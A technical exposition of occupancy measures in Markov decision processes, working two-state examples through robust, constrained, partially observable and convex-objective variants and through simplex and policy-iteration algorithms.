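In the finite polytope, every vertex comes from a deterministic policy, and every other point is a mixture of vertices. The first property also holds in much more general settings. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, study undiscounted total cost in processes with a cost-free final state. Some policies may never reach that state, so their expected numbers of visits can be infinite. They prove that every extreme point with a finite total expected number of visits still comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

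An occupancy measure is not always a mixture of extreme points. For example, a process might have one state and two actions, continue and stop. A policy that continues k times on average before stopping has the occupancy vector (k, 1), where k can be any nonnegative number. These vectors form a half-line whose only extreme point is (0, 1), so no other point on it is a mixture of extreme points. The policy that stops immediately gives (0, 1). The only other deterministic stationary policy never stops, and its occupancy is infinite.

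Piunovskiy and Zhang show that, for a problem with J constraints on further costs, some mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal. They assume that costs are nonnegative, that policies with infinite occupancy are not optimal, and that mild continuity and compactness conditions hold.

Stronger conditions limit how long the process can run. A process is absorbing if its expected running time is finite under every policy. It is uniformly absorbing if the sum over m of the probability that it is still running after m steps converges uniformly over all policies. A discounted process is always uniformly absorbing, because it survives m steps with probability γ^m under every policy.

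An absorbing process need not be uniformly absorbing. Suppose the decision maker starts by picking a positive integer n. With probability 1/n the process enters a corridor n steps long, and otherwise it ends after the first step. The expected length is 1 + n/n = 2 for every n, so the process is absorbing. But for any fixed M, the expected number of steps after step M approaches one as n grows, so part of the occupancy escapes to infinity.

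Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau need the uniform condition for the earlier theorem that a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's returns under d reward functions. The theorem does not require a best policy to exist, because it concerns only the returns that policies achieve. In the one-state example with rewards 1 − 1/n, choosing action n with probability 2^(−n) earns 1 − ln 2, about 0.307. Mixing action 1, which earns 0, with action 2, which earns 1/2, gives the same return when action 2 has weight 0.614.

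Faces are also harder to describe when sets are infinite. In a finite polytope, two occupancy measures that are positive on the same pairs lie in the interior of the same face, so we can extend the segment between them a little beyond either end. In the one-state example, let x(n) = 2^(−n) and let y(n) be proportional to 1/n². Both are positive on every action, but the ratio y(n)/x(n) is unbounded, so moving from x even slightly away from y makes some entry negative. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's description of the faces therefore requires bounded ratios as well as positivity on the same pairs.

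### States that look alike

In a partially observable process, the decision maker sees an observation instead of the state, and several states may give the same observation. A memoryless policy's action probabilities depend only on the current observation.

Suppose that the two states of our example look the same and that every run starts in state 2, so μ = (0, 1). A memoryless policy is then a single number p, the probability of staying. The flow equation for state 1 is

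d(1) = ½ [ p d(1) + (1 − p) d(2) ].

Since d(1) + d(2) = 1, this gives d(1) = (1 − p)/(3 − 2p). As p varies, the occupancy measure traces a curve inside the triangle found earlier for this start distribution:

| p | d(1) | Occupancy measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | (0, 1/3, 0, 2/3) |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | (1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 3/8) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The average of the two endpoints is (0, 1/6, 1/2, 1/3). A stationary policy with this occupancy measure always moves in state 1 but stays in state 2 with probability 3/5, which requires distinguishing the two states. The average is therefore not on the curve, so the feasible set is not convex. Tossing a coin before the start to choose between the two endpoint policies would achieve the average, but a memoryless policy cannot store the result.

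Acting alike in both states means that x(1, stay)/d(1) = x(2, stay)/d(2). Multiplying out the fractions gives

x(1, stay) x(2, move) = x(1, move) x(2, stay).

This equation is quadratic, and the points of the triangle that satisfy it are exactly the points of the curve. Müller and Montúfar prove more generally that any linear condition on a policy becomes a polynomial condition on x when we substitute x(s,a)/d(s) for π(a|s) and multiply by the state occupancies. The degree is the number of states that the condition involves, so a condition on a single state, such as "stay in state 1 at least half the time", remains linear.

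The set of achievable frequencies is therefore the part of the occupancy polytope that satisfies certain polynomial equations and, when observations are noisy, polynomial inequalities. The theorem assumes the positivity condition, which our example violates, but the equation still works in this case. At (0, 0, 1, 0) both sides are zero, and the policy can use the same action probabilities in the unvisited state as in the visited one.

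The objective r·x is still linear, so finding the best memoryless policy is a polynomial program. Müller and Montúfar use this form to solve a navigation problem on a grid. But three useful properties of the linear program disappear, as the example shows when every run starts in state 1. The normalised return is then

p(5 − 4p)/(3 − 2p).

Always staying earns 1 and always moving earns 0. The maximum is 3.5 − √6, about 1.05, at p ≈ 0.89, so the best memoryless policy randomises. This maximum is irrational, although all the data are rational. A linear program with rational data has a rational optimal value, so no such program can give this one exactly. Memory helps, because a decision maker who knows that the run started in state 1 can move once and then stay, which earns 1.5, the same as with full observation.

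The polynomial program can also have local optima that are not global. If runs again start in state 2 but every move now earns 2.5, always moving earns 2.5 and always staying earns 3, while staying with probability 0.3 earns about 2.475. A method that improves p by small steps can therefore get stuck at p = 0. Müller and Montúfar show that when there are two actions and the policy must use the same action probabilities in every state, the return generally has at most |S| critical points strictly between p = 0 and p = 1.

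Müller and Montúfar prove that some optimal memoryless policy is deterministic at every observation that identifies the state, so randomisation is needed only where several states can produce the same observation. They also cite Montúfar and Rauh's result that an optimal policy needs at most as many actions at an observation as there are states that can produce it. In the example that bound is two, and the best policy uses both actions.

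Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general. Müller and Montúfar report that with unlimited memory, finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps and undecidable for an infinite horizon.

Unlimited memory restores the linear structure, but the linear program becomes infinite. The decision maker can track a belief, which is the probability of each state given everything seen so far. The belief is always known, so the beliefs form a fully observable process with infinitely many states. For a finite partially observable process, the set of beliefs is compact and the transitions between beliefs are weakly continuous, so the existence and duality results for infinite sets apply.

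### The polytope depends on the transitions

The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) are the coefficients of the flow equations. If they are uncertain, so is the polytope.

In the earlier two-state process with μ = (1/2, 1/2), transitions become uncertain if staying in state 2 fails with probability q, moving the process to state 1, and the decision maker knows only that q is between 0 and 1/2. The policy (move, stay) has occupancy measure (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) and return 2.25 if q = 0, but occupancy measure (0, 2/5, 3/5, 0) and return 1.8 if q = 1/2.

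Requiring x to satisfy the flow equations for every possible q can exclude good policies. Subtracting the equations for two values of q gives x(2, stay) = 0, so the requirement forbids staying in state 2. The best remaining policy, (stay, move), earns 0.75, although (move, stay) earns at least 1.8 for every q.

In a robust Markov decision process, we seek the policy with the best worst-case return, as if an adversary saw the policy and then picked the transition probabilities from a given set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that frequencies play no role in the main theory because each flow equation involves the transitions from all state-action pairs, and the polytope also depends on the start distribution. If only the rewards are uncertain, the polytope stays fixed and frequencies remain useful. For k possible reward vectors, we can maximise z subject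 to z ≤ rᵢ·x for each i, which is again a linear program.

Grand-Clément proves that an optimal robust policy exists for any set of transition probabilities, but it may depend on the history. The usual theory holds under state-action rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice of transitions for one state-action pair never restricts its choice for another. Our example satisfies this condition because only one pair is uncertain. It would not if the same unknown q determined the failure probability in both states.

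With state-action rectangularity, the optimal worst-case values solve a robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where p ranges over the possible next-state distributions of (s,a). The right-hand side still shrinks distances by the factor γ, so there is exactly one solution. A deterministic policy that picks a maximising action in each state is optimal from every start. In the example the worst case is q = 1/2, because state 1 is worth less than state 2. The solution is V = (2.4, 4.8), and the best policy is still (move, stay), with a normalised return of 1.8.

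### A linear program for robust processes

The obvious way to build a linear program is to replace the robust Bellman equation with inequalities, as the value program does. For staying in state 2 this gives

V(2) ≥ 3 + ½ min( V(2), ½V(1) + ½V(2) ).

V(2) only has to be at least as large as the smaller of the two terms, so the inequality means that V(2) ≥ 6 or V(2) ≥ 4 + V(1)/3. An "or" of two inequalities like these is not a linear constraint. The points (2.4, 4.8) and (12, 6) both satisfy all the inequalities of the example, but their midpoint (7.2, 5.4) does not.

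Reversing the inequalities helps only when the policy is fixed. For the policy (move, stay), we can maximise V(1) + V(2) subject to V(1) ≤ V(2)/2, V(2) ≤ 3 + V(2)/2 and V(2) ≤ 3 + V(1)/4 + V(2)/4, which gives V = (2.4, 4.8). To choose among policies, we would need a separate set of constraints for each deterministic policy, and the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of states.

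Zhong and Ye (2026) found a single exact linear program that avoids this enumeration in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It covers state-action rectangular processes whose uncertainty sets are defined by linear constraints with rational coefficients. An earlier convex formulation by Grand-Clément and Petrik was exact only for a modified problem that rewards randomness in the policy.

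The linear program encodes the steps of an algorithm, robust policy iteration. The algorithm starts with any deterministic policy, computes its worst-case values, switches to the best action in each state under those values, and repeats. If it starts from (stay, stay) in the example, the worst-case values are 2 and about 4.67. Moving out of state 1 is then worth 4.67/2 ≈ 2.33, more than the 2 from staying, so the next policy is (move, stay). This policy is optimal, and the algorithm stops.

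Zhong and Ye's program has a block of variables and constraints for each round of this algorithm:

1. One group of variables gives the worst-case values of the current policy. Linear programming duality replaces the adversary's minimisation with linear constraints, and a large constant switches off the constraints for actions that the policy does not use.
2. Another group marks the actions that are best under those values.
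3. A last group forms the next policy from the marked actions, breaking ties by a fixed order.

Each step has its own objective, which makes sense only once the previous step has been solved. The program combines these objectives into one sum, weighting earlier ones so heavily that no gain in a later objective can make up for a loss in an earlier one. This weighting also forces the policy variables to be 0 or 1 without integer constraints. In the last round, the program's optimal solutions give the robust optimal values and exactly the set of optimal stationary policies, including the randomised ones.

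The number of rounds depends on T, the smallest whole number k ≥ 1 with γ^k < (1 − γ)/2. Every T updates permanently eliminate at least one suboptimal action. With A state-action pairs, the program has AT + 1 rounds. In our example, T = 3 and the program has 13 rounds, although one update is enough. With 20 states, 10 actions per state and γ = 0.99, T is 528 and the program has 105,601 rounds. The ordinary occupancy program for a process of that size has 200 variables and 20 equations.

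The result is mainly theoretical. In the two-state example, the largest weight is the 63rd power of a large integer, far too large for ordinary floating-point solvers to handle accurately. Running robust policy iteration directly is more practical. For a fixed discount factor and uncertainty sets that put an interval around each transition probability, Zhong and Ye show that it takes at most a constant multiple of (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS) arithmetic operations, where S is the number of states.

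### When the discount factor is part of the input

The size of the ordinary programs does not depend on γ, but T grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm. T is 7,804 when γ = 1 − 2^(−10), which takes about ten binary digits to write, and about 15 million when γ = 1 − 2^(−20), which takes about twenty. Zhong and Ye's program therefore has polynomial size for any fixed γ, but not when γ is part of the input.

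These processes include two-player games in which the players take turns. A state where the opponent moves becomes a state with one action and uncertain transitions, and the adversary makes the opponent's choice. Zhong and Ye show that if there were an exact linear program of polynomial size for every γ, and we could build and decode it in polynomial time, we could solve parity games in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph with numbered positions, and the winner depends on whether the most important number that keeps recurring is odd or even. The best known algorithms are slightly slower than polynomial, and whether a polynomial one exists is a long-standing open problem.

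Weakening rectangularity rules out an exact rational program even for fixed γ. Under state rectangularity, the adversary's choices in different states are independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Zhong and Ye give an example with γ = 1/2 and two final states, one that earns 0 forever and one that earns 1 forever and is therefore worth 2. In the start state, the decision maker chooses between actions a and b, which both earn 0, and the adversary has two options:

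- a leads to the worthless state and b to the good one, or
- a leads to the good state and b back to the start.

Let v be the value of the start state and z the probability of choosing a. The adversary's two options give 1 − z and z + (1 − z)v/2. The adversary picks the lower one, so the best z makes them equal. This gives z = (2 − v)/(4 − v) and v = 2/(4 − v), so v = 2 − √2 and z = √2 − 1. Both are irrational, so, as with the best memoryless policy, no linear program with rational data can give them exactly.

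## Constraints and nonlinear objectives on the polytope

The process is again finite, fully observed and known, so the occupancy polytope is unchanged. We first add constraints to the occupancy program, then replace the linear return with a nonlinear objective. In both cases the optimum may no longer be a vertex of the occupancy polytope.

### Limits on cost

Suppose that each state-action pair also has a cost c(s,a), such as energy use, and that the expected discounted total cost must not exceed D. The derivation that turned the return into a weighted sum of occupancies works for costs too, so the total is c·x/(1 − γ). The limit becomes

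c·x ≤ b, with b = (1 − γ)D,

which is one more linear inequality in the occupancy program. A process with such limits is a constrained Markov decision process. *Linear Programming Methods* writes the inequality with D on the right, although its frequencies sum to 1. That makes the limit too loose by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

In the two-state process with μ = (1/2, 1/2), let us cap the frequency of staying in state 2 at 5/8. The unconstrained optimum, (move, stay), has frequency 3/4 there, so the cap rules it out. As before, write u for x(1, move) and v for x(2, move). Then x(2, stay) = 1/2 − 2v + u, and the cap says u ≤ 1/8 + 2v. The normalised return is

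2 + u − 5v ≤ 2.125 − 3v.

The maximum is at v = 0 and u = 1/8, which gives x = (1/4, 1/8, 5/8, 0) with return 2.125. Dividing each entry of x by its state total gives a policy that stays in state 1 with probability (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3 and always stays in state 2. No deterministic stationary policy that satisfies the cap has a return above 2.

The cap cuts one corner off the kite along a line. The new optimum is where this line crosses the side between (stay, stay) and (move, stay). That point is a vertex of the smaller polygon but not of the kite, so it does not correspond to a deterministic stationary policy.

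Other policies have the same occupancy measure. We can toss a fair coin before the start to choose between (stay, stay) and (move, stay), whose frequencies of 1/2 and 3/4 average to 5/8. A deterministic policy that depends on time also works, staying in state 1 at time 0 and moving out at time 1. Moving at time t gives x(1, move) = (1/4)(1/2)^t, so for caps between 1/2 and 3/4, such a policy works only at 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on.

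A set of limits can also be impossible to meet. For example, no policy stays in state 2 with frequency 0.8, so a solver would report that the program with that requirement is infeasible.

### How much randomisation K limits require

With K limits, we add a variable for the unused part of each allowance, as in the workshop example of the first section. The program then has |S| + K equations, so a vertex has at most |S| + K positive entries. Every visited state needs at least one action with positive frequency, which leaves at most K extra actions, so the policy randomises in at most K states. Unvisited states do not change this bound, because no positive entries appear in their flow equations. If a limit has some allowance left over, its added variable is one of the positive entries, so only limits that hold with equality can add an action. With 20 states, 10 actions and 3 limits, some optimal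 x has at most 23 positive entries out of 200.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves this bound for countably many states and compact action sets. It also gives a second kind of optimal policy, which randomises only before some step and is deterministic and stationary from that step onward, with randomisation adding at most K actions in total. In the example, such a policy can start in state 1 and toss one fair coin at time 0 to decide whether to move or stay forever. The stationary policy may need a new toss at every step while the run remains in state 1.

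For infinite state spaces, *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) shows that when d linear totals of x are fixed, the extreme points come from policies that mix at most d + 1 actions in any state. If the model is also atomless, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability, the extreme points come from deterministic policies. Randomness in the state can then replace the coin flip. For example, if state 1 included a random number between 0 and 1 that the decision maker could see, they could stay whenever the number was below 2/3.

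For long-run average reward, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* also bounds the number of randomised states by K in unichain processes, and *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) bounds it by the number of binding constraints in communicating processes.

### The multiplier and why it is not enough

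The limit adds one variable λ ≥ 0 to the value program:

minimise (1 − γ) μ·V + λb subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every pair (s,a).

For a fixed λ this is the ordinary value program with the penalised reward r − λc. The gap identity also gains one term. If the slacks are those of the penalised reward, then for any x in the occupancy polytope

(1 − γ) μ·V + λb − r·x = Σ x(s,a) slack(s,a) + λ(b − c·x).

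A feasible x is optimal exactly when some feasible V and λ make both terms on the right zero.

In the example λ = 1, and the penalised reward is (1, 0, 2, 0). Its value function is V = (2, 4), and the dual objective is (1/2)(3) + 5/8 = 2.125, the same as the return. As a price, the multiplier means that raising the cap by 0.01 raises the return by 0.01. The price changes when the optimum moves to another side of the kite:

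| Cap b on staying in state 2 | Optimal stationary policy | Multiplier | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | stay in state 1, randomise in state 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 + 2.5b |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | randomise in state 1, stay in state 2 | 1 | 1.5 + b |
| 3/4 or more | (move, stay) | 0 | 2.25 |

At the ends of each range the policy is deterministic.

Finding λ and solving the process with the penalised reward does not necessarily give an optimal policy for the constrained problem. At λ = 1 the penalised reward is (1, 0, 2, 0), so staying in state 1 is worth 1 + 2/2 = 2 and moving is worth 4/2 = 2. Every policy that stays in state 2 is therefore optimal for this reward, including (move, stay), which breaks the cap, and (stay, stay), which earns only 2. Changing λ slightly does not help, because the only optimal policy is (move, stay) just below 1 and (stay, stay) just above 1. The same problem arises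 in every constrained process whose optimum must randomise, since a linear objective with a unique maximum over a polytope attains it at a vertex, which corresponds to a deterministic policy.

Since λ is positive, the cap must hold with equality, and only one point on the tied side satisfies x(2, stay) = 5/8.

In larger problems this last step is hard. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that recovering an optimal policy from the multipliers is generally no easier than solving the original problem. Many methods adjust λ step by step and then average the policies they passed through, and the result depends on whether they average occupancy measures or action probabilities. If a method alternates between (stay, stay) and (move, stay), the average occupancy measure is the correct (1/4, 1/8, 5/8, 0). Averaging the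 action probabilities instead gives a policy that stays in state 1 with probability 1/2, and its frequency of staying in state 2 is 2/3, above the cap. Grontas and colleagues also point out that there is no straightforward way to average policies represented by neural networks. Their method adds a quadratic term to each intermediate problem, which makes its solution unique, so the last x converges without averaging.

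If some policy has return R and meets the limit with margin m > 0, then the multiplier satisfies λ ≤ (optimal return − R)/m, because the best penalised return is at least that policy's, R + λm. Here (stay, stay) has return 2 and margin 1/8, so λ ≤ 0.125/0.125 = 1, and the multiplier equals this bound. The largest margin that any policy achieves is called the Slater margin. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) proves that a learner's loss also depends on this margin if it must respect the limits in every episode.

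### No policy is best from every start

An unconstrained MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. Adding a constraint removes this guarantee, because the constraint applies to an average over the start distribution.

Suppose every run starts in state 2 and the cap stays at 5/8. The flow equations give x(1, stay) = v − 2u and x(2, stay) = 1 + u − 2v, and the return is 3 + u − 5v. The cap requires v ≥ 3/16 + u/2, so the best choice is u = 0 and v = 3/16. The optimum is (3/16, 0, 5/8, 3/16), with return 2.0625. The policy always stays in state 1 and leaves state 2 with probability 3/13, so it randomises in a different state from before.

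Neither policy is optimal under the other's initial distribution. If the process starts in state 2, the earlier policy never leaves it, so its frequency of staying there is 1, far above the cap. Under μ = (1/2, 1/2), the new policy satisfies the cap but earns about 1.53 instead of 2.125.

Now let the process start in state 2 with probability m:

| m | Optimal stationary policy | Multiplier | Return |
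|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | (move, stay) | 0 | 1.5 + 1.5m |
| 1/4 to 5/8 | randomise in state 1, stay in state 2 | 1 | 1.625 + m |
| 5/8 to 1 | stay in state 1, randomise in state 2 | 2.5 | 2.5625 − 0.5m |

The policy changes with m even within the middle row, where the probability of staying in state 1 is (8m − 2)/3. In the last row, more starts in the better state lower the return. Each such start uses up more of the cap, and beyond m = 5/8 the decision maker has to send runs out of state 2 to stay within the cap.

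The slopes 1.5, 1 and −0.5 decrease, so the optimal return is concave in the start distribution. Tercan and Ozay prove concavity in general. In the example, the even mixture of starts earns 2.125, while the average of the optimal returns from the two states is (1.5 + 2.0625)/2, about 1.78. The mixture earns more because runs from state 1 stay in state 2 with frequency only 1/4, which leaves room for runs from state 2 to stay there throughout.

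Tercan and Ozay mention that a policy that remembers its starting state can be robust to every start distribution, but this requires solving one constrained problem per starting state. In the example, such a policy satisfies the cap from each state separately but earns only 1.78, because it does not pool across starting states.

The dual solution for one start distribution gives an upper bound on the optimal return under another, without solving the program again. The start distribution appears only in the dual objective, so the old V and λ remain feasible, and evaluating that objective at the new distribution gives the bound. With V = (2, 4) and λ = 1, the bound is 1.625 + m, which is exact for m between 1/4 and 5/8. At m = 1 it is 2.625, which is 27 percent above the true optimum of 2.0625.

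On larger problems the bound was much tighter. Tercan and Ozay generated 100 random processes with 100 states, 3 actions and 2 constraints. Even for the start distributions furthest from the original one, the median error was 0.3 percent. For the same distributions, a bound from perturbation theory had a median error of 9 percent. A bound from concavity alone had a median error of 61 percent and required solving 101 constrained problems. Randomly generated processes mix quickly, which probably makes the start distribution matter less than in the two-state example.

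The second experiment used a pendulum with 2,500 states, a torque budget and a penalty for dipping into water. Fixed policies were tested on 100 random start distributions to see how often each stayed feasible and within 0.01 of the optimum. The policy computed for a uniform start passed in 51 percent of cases, the one for upright starts in 33 percent, and the one for hanging starts in 1 percent. The upright policy usually failed by exceeding the torque budget. From an upright start the pendulum rarely reaches the other states, so the policy could use very large torques in those states without raising the average torque much.

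### Concave objectives

Some goals are not sums of rewards. A robot that explores should spread its time evenly, which means maximising the entropy −Σ x(s,a) ln x(s,a). An imitator should bring x close to an expert's occupancy measure x_E, for example by maximising −Σ (x(s,a) − x_E(s,a))². Both functions are concave in x, and maximising such a function over the occupancy polytope is called a convex Markov decision process. If the objective can be any function of x, the problem is called a general-utility process. We can also put upper limits on convex functions of x. For example, Grontas and colleagues require x to stay within a given distance of an expert's occupancy measure or to have at least a given entropy.

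Stationary policies still achieve every point of the polytope, so some stationary policy is optimal, but it need not be deterministic. In the two-state process, the occupancy measure (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) has entropy ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the maximum for any distribution over four pairs. It lies inside the kite and is achieved by the policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step. The occupancy measures of the four deterministic policies have entropies between 0.56 and 0.69.

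We can solve such a problem as a sequence of ordinary linear programs. Near the current point x, a smooth objective f is almost linear, and its gradient plays the role of a reward. One round of the Frank-Wolfe method goes as follows:

1. Compute the reward r(s,a) = ∂f/∂x(s,a) at the current x.
2. Solve the ordinary occupancy program with this reward, which gives a vertex y.
3. Move x part of the way towards y, and repeat.

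Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, credit Hazan and colleagues with introducing this approach for exploration in 2019.

For entropy, the reward is −ln x(s,a), apart from a constant that affects every policy equally, so rarely used pairs earn more. Suppose the current policy stays with probability 3/4 in both states, with x = (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8). The reward is ln(8/3) ≈ 0.98 for staying and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for moving. The best policy under this reward always moves, and its vertex is (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). Going one third of the way from x to this vertex gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), so a single round finds the optimum. The third step must average occupancy measures rather than action probabilities, for the same reason as with limits. Unused pairs would have an infinite reward, so implementations usually add a small constant inside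 the logarithm.

Because f is concave, its maximum over the polytope exceeds f(x) by at most the gradient reward of y minus that of x, so the algorithm can stop once this difference is small enough. In the round above, the difference is 2.08 − 1.26 = 0.82, while f(x) was actually 0.13 below the maximum.

The optimal x is also optimal for the reward computed at x, but we usually cannot recover x from that reward alone. At (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) all four rewards are equal, so every policy is optimal for them. The constrained problem had the same kind of tie, but here it is between all actions in both states. For a related reason, Milosevic and Scherf warn that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the Bellman optimality equation, does not work unchanged on nonlinear objectives.

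Diversity looks similar but has the opposite curvature. A common measure of it is the entropy of several policies' average state occupancy minus the average of their separate entropies. For (stay, move) and (move, stay), with state occupancies (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), it is about 0.13. This measure is convex in the occupancies, so its maximum is reached at a corner, and there can be local maxima that are not global. If the policies start out identical, the measure and its gradient are both 0, so a gradient method never separates them. The Frank-Wolfe guarantee does not cover this case. Milosevic and Scherf argue that deep reinforcement learning can be expected to find only a local optimum even for a linear return, because the map from network parameters to x is not convex, so a differentiable nonlinear objective changes little for those methods. They demonstrate this on a 5 × 5 grid with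 a mixture of two policies that must be diverse while staying close to a given policy.

### One run or many

An occupancy measure is an average over runs. For a linear objective, averaging the objective over single runs gives the same value as evaluating it at the average. For a concave f, the average of f over single runs is at most f of the average, and the difference can be large. Derman's 1970 book already distinguished the two objectives. Mutti and colleagues argue that people usually care about the single-run objective, since an investor, for example, deploys a trading strategy only once.

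The entropy example shows how misleading the average can be. Compare three policies in the two-state process with μ = (1/2, 1/2). The first tosses a fair coin at every step. The second tosses one coin before the start and then follows either (stay, stay) or (move, move) forever. The third is deterministic but depends on the previous action, staying once after arriving in a state and then moving.

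| Policy | Entropy of the average occupancy | Average entropy of one run |
|---|---|---|
| coin at every step | 1.39 | below 0.94 |
| one coin before the start | 1.39 | 0.32 |
| stay once, then move | 1.33 | 1.14 |

The first two policies explore perfectly under the usual objective, but half the runs of the second policy repeat a single state-action pair forever. The third policy ranks last under that objective but first when exploration is measured within a single run.

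Mutti and colleagues found the same reversal in small experiments with a fixed number of steps. In an exploration task with three states, the best policy for a single run was deterministic and history-dependent, and it visited the states equally in every run. The policy that was optimal for the average randomised in all three states and sometimes explored poorly. They also proved that when performance depends on n pooled runs, the loss from optimising for the average instead is at most of order 1/√n.

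They suggested that the difference would fade over an infinite horizon. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, showed that it persists with discounting, because early steps keep most of the weight however long the run is. For strongly curved objectives, they proved that the gap is at least a constant times the variance of a run's occupancy, divided by the number of runs K. The gap equals this bound for the objective −Σ x(s,a)². For the mixed policy from the second section, which follows (move, stay) or (stay, move) with equal probability, this objective is −5/16 at the average occupancy and −3/4 for a single run. The gap is therefore 7/16 for one run and 7/(16K) for K pooled runs.

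The objection therefore applies when there are few runs and the objective is nonlinear. If a thousand robots each explore once and pool their data, the average occupancy is the right quantity. For long-run average frequencies in unichain processes, Santos and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes for stationary policies and any bounded continuous objective, since every run settles into the same frequencies. In multichain processes the gap can remain, because different runs can end up in different recurrent classes.

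Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the number of runs does not matter. This is correct for limits on expected cost, but individual runs can still exceed the limit. Requiring the limit to hold in every run is a different problem. For example, under the optimal policy for the 5/8 cap, every run that starts in state 2 stays there with frequency 1.

One can also optimise the single run directly. Memory is then essential: *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives examples where time-dependent policies beat all stationary ones and history-dependent policies beat all time-dependent ones. But the decision maker only needs to track the current state and the discounted frequencies accumulated so far. If we add this running total to the state and count f(x) once at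 the end, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process with a linear return. Cutting each run off after H steps introduces an error of at most 8Lγ^H, where L bounds how fast f can change. For γ = 1/2 and H = 20, this is less than 0.00001L.

The enlarged process restores the linear structure, but the number of possible running totals grows combinatorially with H, so writing out its occupancy program is impractical beyond small cases. Santos and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current situation and chooses one action at a time.

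Even the average over single runs may hide very bad runs. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should explore three rooms but may break when it enters the third. Trying to enter the third room gives better exploration on most runs and very poor exploration on some. The paper's objective is to minimise the entropic risk measure (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)], where C is the cost of a single run and a larger β gives bad runs more weight. For two equally likely costs of 0 and 1, the measure is near 0.5 for tiny β, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.93 for β = 10.

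The same enlarged process works for this objective. On a 10 × 10 grid where some squares can trap the explorer, raising β from 0.001 to 1000 increased the average cost over 128 runs from 0.167 to 0.30 and cut the worst cost from 0.93 to 0.48.

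## Algorithms and how fast the program can be solved

The occupancy program for a finite discounted process has one variable per state-action pair and one equation per state. In this section, n is the number of states and m the number of state-action pairs, so m = |S||A| when every state has |A| actions. Any general linear programming code can handle a program with 20 states and 10 actions in each, where n = 20 and m = 200. The shape of the occupancy polytope also allows two specialised methods, the simplex method on deterministic policies and Howard's policy iteration. Their running time depends heavily on the discount factor.

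### One pivot of the simplex method

At each vertex, the simplex method divides the variables into basic ones, one per equation, and the rest, which are zero. A pivot raises one of the zero variables, adjusting the basic ones so that the equations still hold, until a basic variable reaches zero. These two variables then swap roles.

Under the positivity condition, every vertex has exactly one positive entry per state, for the action that its deterministic policy takes there. If a pivot raises x(s,a), the next vertex must also have exactly one positive entry per state, so the entry for the old action in s drops to zero. The pivot therefore changes the policy only in state s.

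To choose which variable to raise, the method computes how fast the objective would grow with each one. This rate is the variable's reduced cost. The multipliers of the current vertex are the numbers V that give zero slack to every pair the policy π uses, so they are the policy's own values V^π. The reduced cost of (s,a) is then

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) − V^π(s),

which is the advantage of a in s. Dantzig's rule raises the variable with the largest reduced cost, so here it switches to the action with the largest advantage in the whole process.

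In the two-state process with μ = (1/2, 1/2), start from (stay, stay), with x = (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and V = (2, 6). Moving out of state 1 has advantage 6/2 − 2 = 1, and moving out of state 2 has advantage 2/2 − 6 = −5. The pivot raises u = x(1, move) and keeps x(2, move) at zero, so the flow equations give

x(1, stay) = 1/2 − 2u and x(2, stay) = 1/2 + u.

The occupancy of staying in state 1 falls to zero at u = 1/4. The new vertex is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0), the occupancy measure of the policy that moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. The normalised return rises from 2 to 2.25, a rate of 1 per unit of u, which is the advantage of moving in state 1. At the new vertex V is (3, 6), and the two unused actions, staying in state 1 and moving in state 2, have advantages −0.5 and −4.5. Neither is positive, so the method stops.

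If a policy never visits a state, a pivot in that state changes the policy but not the vertex. With μ = (0, 1), the same pivot from (stay, stay) to (move, stay) leaves x at (0, 0, 1, 0). The advantages do not depend on μ, so we can run the method with any positive μ and avoid such steps.

### Changing many states at once

Ronald Howard's policy iteration, from 1960, also starts by computing V^π but then switches every state to its best action at once. The new policy is at least as good from every starting state because, by the performance difference lemma, its gain is a sum of its occupancies times the advantages of its actions, and none of those advantages is negative. On the polytope, one round can jump between vertices that are up to n edges apart. In each round, both methods solve n linear equations for V^π and then compute m advantages. With 20 states and 10 actions in each, the advantages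 take up to 4,000 multiplications.

Changing the action in more states per round is not always faster. Suppose the example starts from (move, move), where both values are 0. Staying has advantage 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. Dantzig's rule changes only state 2 and reaches the optimum, (move, stay), in one pivot. Howard's method changes both states, reaches (stay, stay), and needs another round to undo the change in state 1. Staying in state 1 had a positive advantage only because the old policy left state 2 immediately, and Howard's method changes that in the same round.
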